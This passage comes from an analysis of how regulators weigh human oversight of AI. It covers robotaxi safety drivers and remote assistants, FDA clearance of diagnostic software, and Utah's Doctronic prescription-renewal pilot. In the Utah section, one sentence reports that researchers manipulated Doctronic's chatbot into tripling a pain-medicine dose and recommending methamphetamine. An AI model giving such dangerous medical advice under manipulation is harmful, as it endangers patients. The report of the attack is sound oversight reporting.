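The estimates of job losses don't help much, because they are closer to counts of people who might be affected than to forecasts of how many will lose work, or when. The R Street commentary attributes to the union an estimate that more than 200,000 drivers' jobs are at risk, while *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026) reports around 400,000. If jobs are the real concern, the state could also pay for retraining or support drivers' incomes. A safety requirement is an indirect way to protect drivers' livelihoods, and it gives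 everyone a reason to argue about crash data when they actually disagree about wages.

### Other seats, other rules

California's first phase requires the person to sit where the controls are. Other places have allowed the person to move gradually.

When Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it put an employee called a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. Tesla did this by choice, since Texas did not require a safety driver. The monitor could stop the car but had no pedals and could not easily steer. When Tesla added freeway trips in September 2025, it put the monitor in the driver's seat for those trips, which suggests that Tesla thought the passenger seat offered too little control at high speed. In January 2026, it began offering some rides in Austin with no monitor in the car.

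Ideally, comparing crash rates before and after Tesla removed the monitors would show what the monitors had contributed. Tesla has to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, but a count of crashes means little without the distance driven. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, complained that most companies don't report their miles, which makes it impossible to calculate a crash rate, and that there is no clear standard for which incidents companies must report. Even with the miles, the comparison would be difficult because Tesla removed the monitors from only a few cars at first, and it had good reason to begin with the cars and routes it trusted most.

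Chinese cities made moving the safety operator to the passenger seat an official step toward driverless permits. In April 2022, Beijing let Baidu and Pony.ai, two robotaxi developers, carry passengers in part of the city with the driver's seat empty and a safety operator in the front passenger seat. Wuhan and Chongqing gave Baidu permits for fully driverless commercial rides in August 2022, and Beijing let both companies remove the operator from the car in March 2023. A person still monitored the driverless cars remotely.

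Moving the safety driver to the passenger seat makes some sense as a test, because if the car can't cope without somebody at the wheel, the company finds out while a person on board can still stop it and help the passengers. But that person can no longer steer, and steering may be what prevents a crash. A regulator that counts this stage as supervised should allow for the supervisor's reduced control.

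New York state law still allows companies to test automated vehicles only with a licensed person in the driver's seat. In August 2025 New York City gave Waymo a permit to test up to eight cars in Manhattan and Downtown Brooklyn, with a trained specialist behind the wheel. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited driverless services outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan the next month because it lacked support in the legislature.

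New York requires a driver for testing but sets no standard a company can meet to remove the driver. A company could drive a million perfect miles in Manhattan and still need one, because only legislators can change the rule. That protects New York from a regulator who gives in too easily. It also gives companies less reason to test there, since good results can't qualify them for a driverless permit.

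### The person in a remote office

After the safety driver leaves the car, a person usually still helps it remotely. California's rules distinguish remote drivers, who steer, brake or accelerate in real time, from remote assistants, who don't drive the vehicle but give it information or a new goal when it meets a situation it can't manage.

The state treats a remote driver much like a safety driver. The remote driver needs a DMV permit, the right class of licence and a clean record, and the company has to explain how it will prevent fatigue. Remote drivers of heavy trucks must also follow the working-hour limits and drug testing rules that apply to other truck drivers.

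A remote assistant only needs a valid driving licence, training, and certification for each type of request. The assistant must be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop and keep it there. For driverless vehicles, the company must also state the connection's average and maximum delay in its safety case.

The rules require the company to describe how it decides how many assistants it needs, but they don't specify how many vehicles one assistant can cover or where the assistant has to be. This flexibility makes sense, because a car that needs help once a week requires less staff than one that needs it every hour. But it leaves the company to judge its own staffing, and the cost of staff gives it a reason to underestimate how many assistants it needs.

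At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, acknowledged that some of the company's remote assistants worked in the Philippines. Senator Edward Markey questioned whether people that far away could safely advise cars on American roads. Waymo later told him that around half of its assistants were abroad, and that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles. That is about one assistant for every 43 vehicles if the whole fleet is on the road.

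China's Ministry of Transport was stricter in its December 2023 guidelines. If a city lets fully driverless taxis use remote safety operators, the guidelines require at least one operator for every three vehicles. At that ratio, a fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 operators on duty, about fourteen times as many as Waymo had.

Supervision means different things in the two cases. A person supervising three vehicles can check each one regularly, though not watch them all properly. With 43, the person can only respond when a car signals for help, and will not notice one that makes a mistake without signaling. Waymo's system may be good enough that this rarely matters. If so, the safety comes from the system, and a regulator shouldn't count the assistants as remote safety drivers.

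A remote assistant's distance from the car matters less than the debate suggested. An assistant who never steers can tolerate some delay, so one in Manila may be as good as one in Arizona. The stronger objection to foreign staff is accountability, because it is harder for a state to inspect their workplace or discipline them.

### Cars without controls

In July 2026, NHTSA approved Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, to charge for rides in vehicles without steering wheels or other manual controls. Zoox had offered free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco since 2025. It still needs state and local permission before it can charge.

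Federal vehicle standards are written for vehicles with human drivers, so Zoox needed an exemption. Federal law ordinarily caps such exemptions at 2,500 vehicles in any twelve months, and Zoox must also report to the regulator. The cap limits the harm from a fault even if nobody notices it, whereas a safety driver has to notice a fault to intervene. The regulator can learn about problems from Zoox's reports, but only if they are complete.

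Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that Zoox had not provided detailed evidence. The group's general counsel, Peter Kurdock, told the Associated Press that there was "no data behind the promises". If he is right, the approval has the same weakness as an untested human presence requirement, and replacing the person with a cap only reduces the scale of the risk.

California can order a company to put a person back in its vehicles, but that person can't drive a car with no steering wheel or pedals. They could help passengers, talk to the police or perhaps stop the vehicle. A regulator that approves a car without these controls has to rely on other restrictions if something goes wrong.

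### Cutting the roads instead

California used one of those restrictions on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several of the cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

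The state took Waymo's cars off freeways, where the problem had appeared. A safety driver would probably have recognised a row of patrol cars, so requiring drivers on freeway trips might also have worked, but only if they stayed attentive after hours in which the car needed no help. The fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018 happened with a safety driver at the wheel. Keeping the cars off freeways avoids relying on a driver's attention, but it also rules out every freeway trip that would have gone well.

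Waymo has a strong argument that its cars should keep running elsewhere. Its own analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, far more than the 100,000 miles that California requires. In that analysis, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been. That difference is large enough that it would remain even if the analysis contained fairly large errors.

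Waymo chose the method behind the figure, and the result depends on how well it matched its cars to human drivers on similar roads. The figure is an average, so it can hide poor performance in rare situations such as a closed freeway. It counts injuries, and Waymo says the incidents that led to the bar caused none. It also does not cover Tesla or Zoox, whose cars use different systems.

Waymo's remote assistants were on duty during those driverless miles, so the comparison is between human drivers and Waymo's cars with their remote staff. It can't show how the cars would do with half as many assistants, or whether a safety driver would have prevented some of the crashes.

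Under the April rules, Waymo can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has fixed the fault. Such data is a more relevant test than another 25,000 miles of driving, because a car could easily drive that far without encountering a closed freeway.

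## What does a clinician's involvement buy in medical device clearance?

A company that wants to remove the clinician from its medical software has to change the software's intended use, much as a robotaxi company has to apply for a different permit to remove its safety driver. The intended use is the official statement of what a device is for and who uses it, and the FDA relies on it to decide what evidence the device needs. If one product "assists the clinician" and another makes the diagnosis, their makers have to prove different things, even if both products run the same code on the same X-rays.

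### The two routes to market

If a similar device is already on sale, a company can usually take the 510(k) route, which requires it to show that its product is substantially equivalent to the earlier device, known as the predicate. The two don't have to be identical, but the FDA compares their intended use, design, performance and safety.

A company with no suitable predicate can ask for a De Novo classification. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, this route is for new kinds of device whose risks the agency can control with general rules and, if necessary, special rules for that kind of device. A device may have to take this route because its intended use is new. If the FDA grants the request, the device becomes a predicate, and competitors can then use the 510(k) route, which the FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021) calls "less burdensome."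 If the FDA declines, the company can't legally sell the device.

This gives developers a reason to keep the clinician in the intended use. Since the early 2000s, companies have sold software that marks suspicious areas on scans (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). A new product of that type therefore has plenty of predicates, whereas diagnostic AI that replaced the clinician had none before 2018.

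### From triage to autonomous diagnosis

The evidence changes with the share of the reading that the software takes over.

| Type | What the software does | What the clinician still does | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Alerts clinicians to scans that look urgent | Reads every scan | The software's accuracy, and how much sooner clinicians see urgent scans |
| Detection aid | Marks places that may be abnormal | Reads every scan and judges the marks | The software's accuracy, and a study of clinicians using it |
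| Diagnostic aid | Also judges how suspicious a finding is | Makes the diagnosis | The software's accuracy, and a study of clinicians using it |
| Autonomous | Reports a result by itself | Acts on the result | The software's accuracy in the conditions where people will use it |

BriefCase is triage software that looks for collapsed lungs. *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide from RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, reports the results of testing the software on 619 chest X-rays, 139 of which showed a collapsed lung. BriefCase flagged 94.2% of those 139, missing about eight, and raised about 44 false alarms.

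With triage software, a radiologist should find those eight cases when their turn comes, so the patients wait as long as they would have without the software. If BriefCase reported scans alone, the same eight patients might go home with a collapsed lung. The radiologist makes the misses tolerable, and the federal rule, in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, requires the algorithm's accuracy and evidence of effective triage, such as quicker review. This is reasonable as long as radiologists read the unflagged scans as carefully as they did before. If they begin to treat "not flagged" as "normal", they are using the software to clear scans, which nobody tested it to do.

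### What a reader study measures

For detection aids, the FDA wants evidence that the algorithm helps clinicians, in addition to evidence that it is accurate, according to Innolitics' *Reference Guide for Testing Expectations for AI/ML-Enabled SaMD*. Companies usually show the benefit to clinicians with a reader study.

The company first collects scans for which it has a trusted answer, typically the consensus of several radiologists. It then recruits other radiologists to read them with and without the software. In the design that regulators often expect, every reader reads every scan both ways, usually weeks apart so that they don't remember the first reading. Because radiologists vary a lot, the results of a study with only one or two of them might reflect those readers' skill more than the software's effect.

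Researchers then compare the two sets of readings, and may look at sensitivity (the share of diseased patients that readers identify) and specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly clear). They often also use the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen diseased scan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

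Suppose 100 scans show cancer. Radiologists find 80 of them unaided and 86 with the software, which finds only 70 by itself. The software is a useful aid because it finds some cancers that the radiologists missed, but it would be a poor replacement for them. Another product might find 90 by itself but raise the radiologists only to 82, because they dismiss many of its correct marks, so it might do better alone. A good result in a reader study, which tests clinicians using the software, therefore can't support a claim that the software works autonomously. A company that makes that claim has to test the software without a clinician to correct it.

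A reader study has an advantage over the conditions in Utah and California because it measures how well the person and the machine perform together, which Doctronic's patient counts and California's test miles do not. But the readers know they are in a study and have no patients waiting. The scans also usually show disease far more often than those in a normal day's work, which helps keep readers alert. A study that lasts a few sessions can't show whether radiologists trust the software more after using it for a year. An improved average also doesn't show the catch rate, since readers can benefit from the software's correct marks while accepting many of its wrong ones.

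### IDx-DR and the first autonomous authorisation

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The company applied through the De Novo route on 12 January and received authorisation 89 days later.

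The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes, none with a previous diagnosis of retinopathy, at ten primary care sites. The people who ran the software had never photographed an eye. After four hours of training, they took the pictures and obtained a result. At the same visit, a professional photographer took more detailed images with a different camera. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded those images without seeing the software's result.

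The company could fully analyse the results for 819 participants, and the experts found more than mild retinopathy in 198 of them. IDx-DR detected 173 of these cases and missed 25. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 participants and would have sent 65 to a specialist unnecessarily. The trial had recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes. After a correction for this, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%, above the thresholds of 85% and 82.5% that the company had discussed with the FDA beforehand. Utah's contract with Doctronic has no such thresholds.

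IDx-DR passed narrowly on sensitivity. The 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below 85%. Forty participants also lacked a complete expert grading. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, though Abràmoff and colleagues calculate that even this would have ruled out the trial's definition of inferior performance. Testing in ordinary clinics mattered, because an almost identical version had scored 97% on a laboratory dataset.

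The case for leaving out the clinician was stronger than it looks from these numbers. In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading standard, though the comparison is rough because the patients were different. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should, and requiring an eye specialist to confirm every result would have brought back the shortage the software was supposed to relieve.

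Removing the specialist also made it easier to miss other eye diseases, a drawback that sensitivity doesn't measure. The software didn't refer six participants who had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma that an eye specialist might have noticed. The FDA dealt with this through a warning on the label that IDx-DR doesn't screen for glaucoma and that patients should be checked for it separately.

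The FDA limited the product in other ways too. Its decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, restricts use to adults without a previous diagnosis and to one model of camera. The company must provide training, and a protocol sets out which software changes need a new clearance.

A clinician is also involved after a positive result, because the patient goes to an eye specialist. After a negative one, the software's advice is to screen again in 12 months, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, so a missed case could wait a year. That delay is easier to accept for a disease that usually develops slowly than for a collapsed lung, and IDx-DR caught 37 of the 38 participants whose sight was under threat. This explains how the FDA could let IDx-DR work alone with a lower sensitivity than BriefCase, which works alongside a radiologist.

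### Autonomous clearances since 2018

Competitors have used the route IDx-DR opened. EyeArt received clearance in 2020, and the FDA (2022) cleared another retinal system, AEYE-DS, through a 510(k) in the class created for IDx-DR. Companies taking this easier route still had to test their software on its own, because the special rules for that class require clinical performance data. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of AEYE-DS in more than 1,200 patients. IDx-DR's maker says more than 1,000 clinics use its system, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*.

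American radiology has moved more slowly towards autonomy. In September 2026 the FDA cleared chest X-ray software derived from a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Although the technology is newer, the software has the familiar role of helping to detect and locate abnormalities (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*).

Some companies want AI to write the first draft of radiology reports. The FDA gave Aidoc's drafting software a Breakthrough Device Designation in June 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Harrison.ai announced one for its own product in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation offers companies faster dealings with the agency, but it doesn't permit them to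 sell the software.

If the FDA clears these products, "draft" could serve the same purpose as "assists" does now. The radiologist would still sign the report, but would start from finished text instead of a blank page and a few marks. A useful reader study would put known errors into the drafts and count how many the radiologists correct.

### The exemption for software that gives advice

The Cures Act exemption lets some advice software avoid FDA review, but independent review by the professional is only one of its four tests. The software must also support a professional's decision, work with medical information such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines, and not analyse medical images or signals.

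The rule against analysing images excludes every product in the table above. A company can't avoid review of software that examines X-rays by adding a radiologist, but it may be able to avoid review of software that examines patient records by adding a doctor.

The independent review test depends on what the maker intends. The law, as quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), covers software meant to enable a review, so that "it is not the intent" that the professional rely primarily on its recommendations. A program could satisfy this by showing its reasons next to its advice, even if most doctors never read them. The clinician's involvement gains the maker the most here, with the least evidence, because the maker doesn't have to run a reader study or show that anyone reviews the reasons.

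The FDA published a revised interpretation of these tests on 6 January 2026, replacing guidance from 2022. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had said that the older guidance added conditions that weren't in the law and held back useful products. One change, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness*, is that the agency will use enforcement discretion for certain prediction software, meaning that it will choose not to enforce device rules that still apply to it. Utah's licensing division has done much the same for Doctronic.

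Law firms disagree about how much has changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, while Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) finds the framework intact but expects it to allow new kinds of output. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) sees a significant shift, but its assessment also covers looser guidance on wellness products and the FDA's withdrawal, a day later, of its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Even an incremental change could determine whether a developer of prediction software needs clearance.

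The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim of the changes was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) object in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency didn't ask for public comment first, which they consider unusual for changes that were more than minor. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) invites comments at any time, but the new policy is already in use.

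### MASAI and the second radiologist

European breast screening offers much better evidence about what happens when people do less of the reading. Screening programmes there commonly have two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The radiologists could also consult the AI's findings.

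An early safety analysis covered 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under double reading, a difference just short of statistical significance. False positives were 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that a later analysis found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0, with 44% less reading for radiologists.

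Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the patient. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening appointment, as a fair measure of what screening missed. The group screened with AI support had 12% fewer. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but the researchers had designed the trial to test whether AI support was no worse than double reading, and it met that standard.

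MASAI is strong evidence for replacing most second readings with this AI, at least in a programme like Sweden's. It is much weaker evidence for removing the first reader, because a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. Double reading of 1,000 examinations takes 2,000 readings, and a 44% cut leaves about 1,120. If a radiologist must read every examination, the number can't fall below 1,000, so a programme that wants to save much more has to let some mammograms go without a radiologist's reading.

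### Scans that no radiologist reads

European rules already allow this for some products. In 2022 ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received a CE mark, the certification a medical device needs for sale in the EU. *AI Enters the Radiology Department* explains that ChestLink checks chest X-rays for 75 abnormalities, writes a report if it finds none and passes every other image to a radiologist.

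On 2 September 2026, the Berlin company Vara (2026) announced the first such certification for breast screening. Its software may report mammograms that it classes as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads the rest. The certificate covers only organised screening, not women who come to a clinic with symptoms. Around 97% of screening mammograms are normal, so the software could greatly reduce radiologists' reading, though it won't class every normal mammogram as clearly normal.

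Vara had earlier obtained certification for its AI as an independent second reader. It cites PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women, as part of the evidence for the new mark. Constantin points out that this study tested a different mode of use. A good result with radiologists still reading can't show how many cancers would be missed without them, for the same reason that a reader study can't support a claim about autonomous use.

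The company puts more weight on a monitoring system called ATMON. It tracks equipment changes, daily performance signals, cancer detection and recall rates at each site, and sends all of a site's mammograms back to radiologists if the numbers leave set limits. This is a sensible safeguard in case a new scanner makes the AI less accurate, but it will be slower to reveal missed cancers. A site that screens 1,000 women a month might expect six cancers, and if the AI started to miss one of them, the drop to five would look like chance for many months.

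Vara's press release describes ATMON as the continuous human oversight that the EU's AI Act "will require". This is generous, because software does the monitoring and radiologists return only when it alerts them. Their role is closer to that of Waymo's remote assistants than to that of a second reader.

The Medical Device Regulation, the EU law behind the CE mark, contains no human oversight requirement, according to Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices*. The AI Act adds one. Makers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand, monitor and override them, and hospitals must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed removing most medical devices from the Act. Parliament and the Council left that proposal out of their agreement of 7 May 2026, so Hogan Lovells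 expects the oversight duties to remain. The Act was originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, and the Commission has proposed allowing a delay until August 2028.

Vara itself doesn't expect screening programmes to adopt the autonomous mode immediately, because national guidelines have to permit it first. That requirement gives health authorities a second chance to ask for a trial like MASAI, but with no human reader for the clearest cases.

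### Does anyone check how clinicians use the software?

US regulators mostly don't check whether clinicians use a device as its label assumes. The special rules for IDx-DR's class cover software validation, trial data, training and labelling, but don't require anyone to measure what happens in clinics afterwards. Makers must report serious injuries and malfunctions, but a radiologist who agrees with a wrong result is unlikely to report it as a malfunction. Federal law also generally lets doctors use a legally sold device as they think best, so the label restricts the company's claims more than the doctor's behaviour.

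The FDA acknowledged part of this problem in April 2026. Harrison.ai had asked it to exempt some radiology aids and triage software from further 510(k) reviews if the maker already held a clearance for a similar product. Instead of those reviews, the company offered monitoring after sale, transparency and training. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company argued that in the United States, AI helps with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks and the shortage of radiologists could reach up to 42,000 by 2033. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that entirely new products could reach patients without review.

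The agency refused partly because of the limitations of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* (2026). Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the agency also reasoned that one clearance doesn't prove a company will develop its next product well. The refusal shows that a radiologist's involvement wasn't enough to secure an exemption, since all the products in the petition would have involved a radiologist. If monitoring is too weak to replace a review of the software, it is probably also too weak to show whether radiologists are still checking the software.

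The shortage of radiologists makes this more pressing. A detection aid is labeled on the assumption that a radiologist reads the whole scan and then considers the marks, which saves little time and may add some. A hospital that can't hire enough radiologists wants software that speeds up each reading, and the easiest way to get that is for the radiologist to look mainly at the areas the software marks.

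## How does Utah exchange physician review for AI prescribing?

Utah's contracts for AI prescribing set how many prescriptions physicians must review, whether they do so before or after the pharmacy receives them, and when the company can move to lighter review. By contrast, the label on a radiology aid is written on the assumption that a radiologist will check the software's work, but it doesn't specify how much. Utah signed its first AI prescribing contract, with Doctronic, in October 2025 and has asked for more in later ones.

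### What a regulatory mitigation agreement does

A regulatory mitigation agreement is a Utah contract that temporarily and conditionally suspends enforcement of specified rules for an AI product. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, negotiates these agreements, but the agency that regulates the field must also sign them, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For prescriptions, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing, which can discipline physicians and act against anyone who practises without a licence.

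Each agreement covers one company, one product and one set of tasks, so a competitor with an identical system would need its own. It suspends only Utah's enforcement of the listed rules. Federal law still applies, but the Associated Press reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in the Doctronic pilot.

The office makes these agreements mainly to gather evidence on whether a rule should change. The first term can last up to 12 months. Doctronic's contract allows one extension of up to 12 more, but the office now says it may grant two. A company could therefore operate for up to three years, but would then have to stop unless the state had changed the rule.

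### What Doctronic agreed to

The contract lists 192 drugs, from ibuprofen and vitamin D to antidepressants and blood thinners. A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the bottle or an old label. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription, then asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It then either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. It must pass the case to a physician if the dose in the database differs from the one on the bottle.

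Doctronic wrote most of these terms. Its application became Schedule B, the contract's safety protocol, and some of the promotional language remains, so a binding state document now describes the product as "the world's best artificial intelligence health assistant". Schedule B limits how many refills a patient can get before seeing a clinician but, as with the benchmarks, doesn't give a number. An applicant has little reason to propose a number it might fail to meet, so a regulator that adopts the applicant's plan has to add the numbers itself.

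Schedule B also helps define Doctronic's legal duties. Utah requires telehealth providers to document a patient's history and symptoms, and to refer patients elsewhere when necessary. The contract treats the AI as meeting these duties if it follows the company's own workflow. The contract also excuses the AI from keeping medical records and making them available to patients.

The application offered limited evidence that the AI could do this job. It cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which the AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time and the treatment plans aligned in 99.2% of cases. Doctronic's two founders were among the study's authors. The larger problem is that the study tested how the AI handled new complaints, but in the pilot the AI decides whether someone should stay on a drug they already take. Most of the evidence about renewals therefore had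 to come from the physicians' reviews.

### How many renewals physicians check

MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, but the original signed contract counted 250 patients in total. The state later amended the contract to terms close to those reported. Each group of medicines now moves to the second phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

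The amendment fixes a serious weakness in the original count. Most of the first 250 patients could have renewed cholesterol or blood pressure drugs, and the AI could then have started renewing blood thinners when reviewers had checked very few of those prescriptions. The contract lists nine drug classes. If the state's groups match them, physicians will review 2,250 prescriptions before they are issued, and a class that few patients request could stay under full review for a long time.

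The other conflict is over the second phase, in which Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic would check 10% of cases. The contract requires physicians to check all of them, and the office did not mention a reduction in its account of the amendments.

A pharmacist also handles every prescription in all three phases. Doctronic must tell pharmacists which renewals came from its AI, and a pharmacist with concerns about one can send it to a Doctronic physician. This is a useful check because the pharmacist doesn't work for Doctronic. But the pharmacist presumably sees only the prescription and not the interview behind it, so they can more easily notice a strange dose than a question the AI failed to ask.

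### The physician who only lends a name

Each renewal carries the name of a licensed physician, who may know nothing about the patient once physicians stop reviewing renewals before they are issued. The contract protects this "named prescriber" only if the physician has no direct contact with a patient or another health care provider.

The protection therefore depends on the physician staying out of the case. A physician who phones a patient about a worrying answer, or discusses the renewal with a pharmacist, seems to lose it. Reviewing a renewal is also doing more than letting one's name be used, so the clause probably doesn't cover reviewers in the first phase. If so, it will protect physicians in more cases as reviews become less frequent.

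There is a good argument for this, since it would be unfair to discipline someone for a decision they never saw. But in the final phase, there may be no licensed person who answers to the division for most renewals. The office writes in its FAQ that licensed professionals are responsible for what each tool does and that their licensing standards are "untouched". The standards are still in the law, but the division has promised not to enforce some of them against Doctronic's named prescribers.

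### The dispute with the medical board

The pilot went live in December 2025 (Deseret News, 2026), and the state announced it in January. By March, outside experts had begun to question it. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, thought the doctor shortage meant the pilot deserved "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand", according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

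But Mello found little evidence of how well the system worked. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that she also found no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's own findings. She pointed out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check for other health problems. Reviewing the AI's renewals can't measure this loss, because patients would miss those visits even if every renewal were correct.

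Security researchers also announced in March that they had tricked Doctronic's AI into tripling a patient's dose of pain medicine and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) points out that they used the company's public chatbot and that the refill system has some separate safeguards. A physician reviewing a renewal would probably notice a tripled dose, but in the second phase they would do so only after the pharmacy had the prescription.

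On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot. They complained that they had learned of it late. They also argued that a refill is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and ask whether the drug still works, so patients who skip these checks could spend months or years on outdated treatment. Schedule B had included a promise to share the pilot's benchmark results with the board.

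The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day, saying that physicians' review of every refill kept the pilot at the standard of care. It also reminded the board that its role was advisory and suggested that writing the letter outside a public meeting sidestepped the purpose of the state's open meetings law.

The state's answer was accurate in April, but it addressed only part of the objection. The board was worried about refills without a physician's assessment, which the contract is supposed to allow eventually. If the pilot was safe because a physician reviewed every refill, the state would need a new answer once those reviews stopped. The state had other arguments, including the restricted drug list and its power to cancel the agreement, but it gave the physicians' review as its reason for continuing.

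Officials defended the pilot by pointing to physician review, but Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* advertises to customers the company's authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop". That phrase describes what the contract would eventually allow. In July 2026 physicians were still reviewing every refill, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), though the company expected to move to full automation soon.

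Doctronic makes its case for ending the reviews in *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk*, arguing that requiring a physician to review every simple renewal means accepting the doctor shortage as permanent. It also says that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, one of the company's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that difficulty getting a prescription explains about 30% of the problem, a figure that includes people who can't afford the drug. That would be at most 37,500 deaths, and faster renewals could prevent only some of them. Preventing even a small fraction would matter, but the state has to weigh that benefit against the harm from wrong renewals, which nobody has measured yet.

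Physicians' groups continued to press for review. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to argue for strong safeguards and preserve physician oversight.

### What the reviewer can see

The quality of a review is limited by the information the reviewer has. In May 2026 Utah considered whether to require Doctronic to obtain patients' medical records. The pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not their blood tests, blood pressure or new diagnoses. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that such information matters most in treating long-term illness, which the pilot covers.

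Under the strictest option, Doctronic could renew a drug only if it could retrieve the patient's record or the patient agreed to a free video appointment. The office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage either step and record the reason if a patient refused. It worried that a strict rule would exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate. It also noted that doctors and pharmacists often renew prescriptions without a full record, and that the drug list already left out medicines that require routine laboratory monitoring.

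These are reasonable arguments. The office's other argument, that a physician already reviewed every renewal in the first phase, is weaker. That review is temporary, and the physicians judged renewals on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient's kidneys have deteriorated without the patient knowing, the pharmacy database won't show it to the AI or the reviewer. The physicians' review had already helped Doctronic get permission and avoid suspension, and it then helped the company avoid a stricter safeguard.

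The memorandum proposed stricter rules for individual drugs. It would remove flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list. For certain blood thinners, it proposed questions about bleeding before every refill, a physician visit after about 90 days, and a physician's review twice a year after that, with current laboratory results on file. Patients who take prednisone long term would see a physician at day 60 and then every three months.

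Conditions like these are probably more useful than a random sample because they place physicians where a mistake would do the most harm and continue for as long as the patient takes the drug. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, an ingredient in some headache medicines, from the pilot. Its slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, also list better record requirements and clearer procedures for certain drugs among the improvements.

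The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, as Mello had. The contract left patients free to seek any legal remedy, but Doctronic's terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals in the pilot.

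### The first five months

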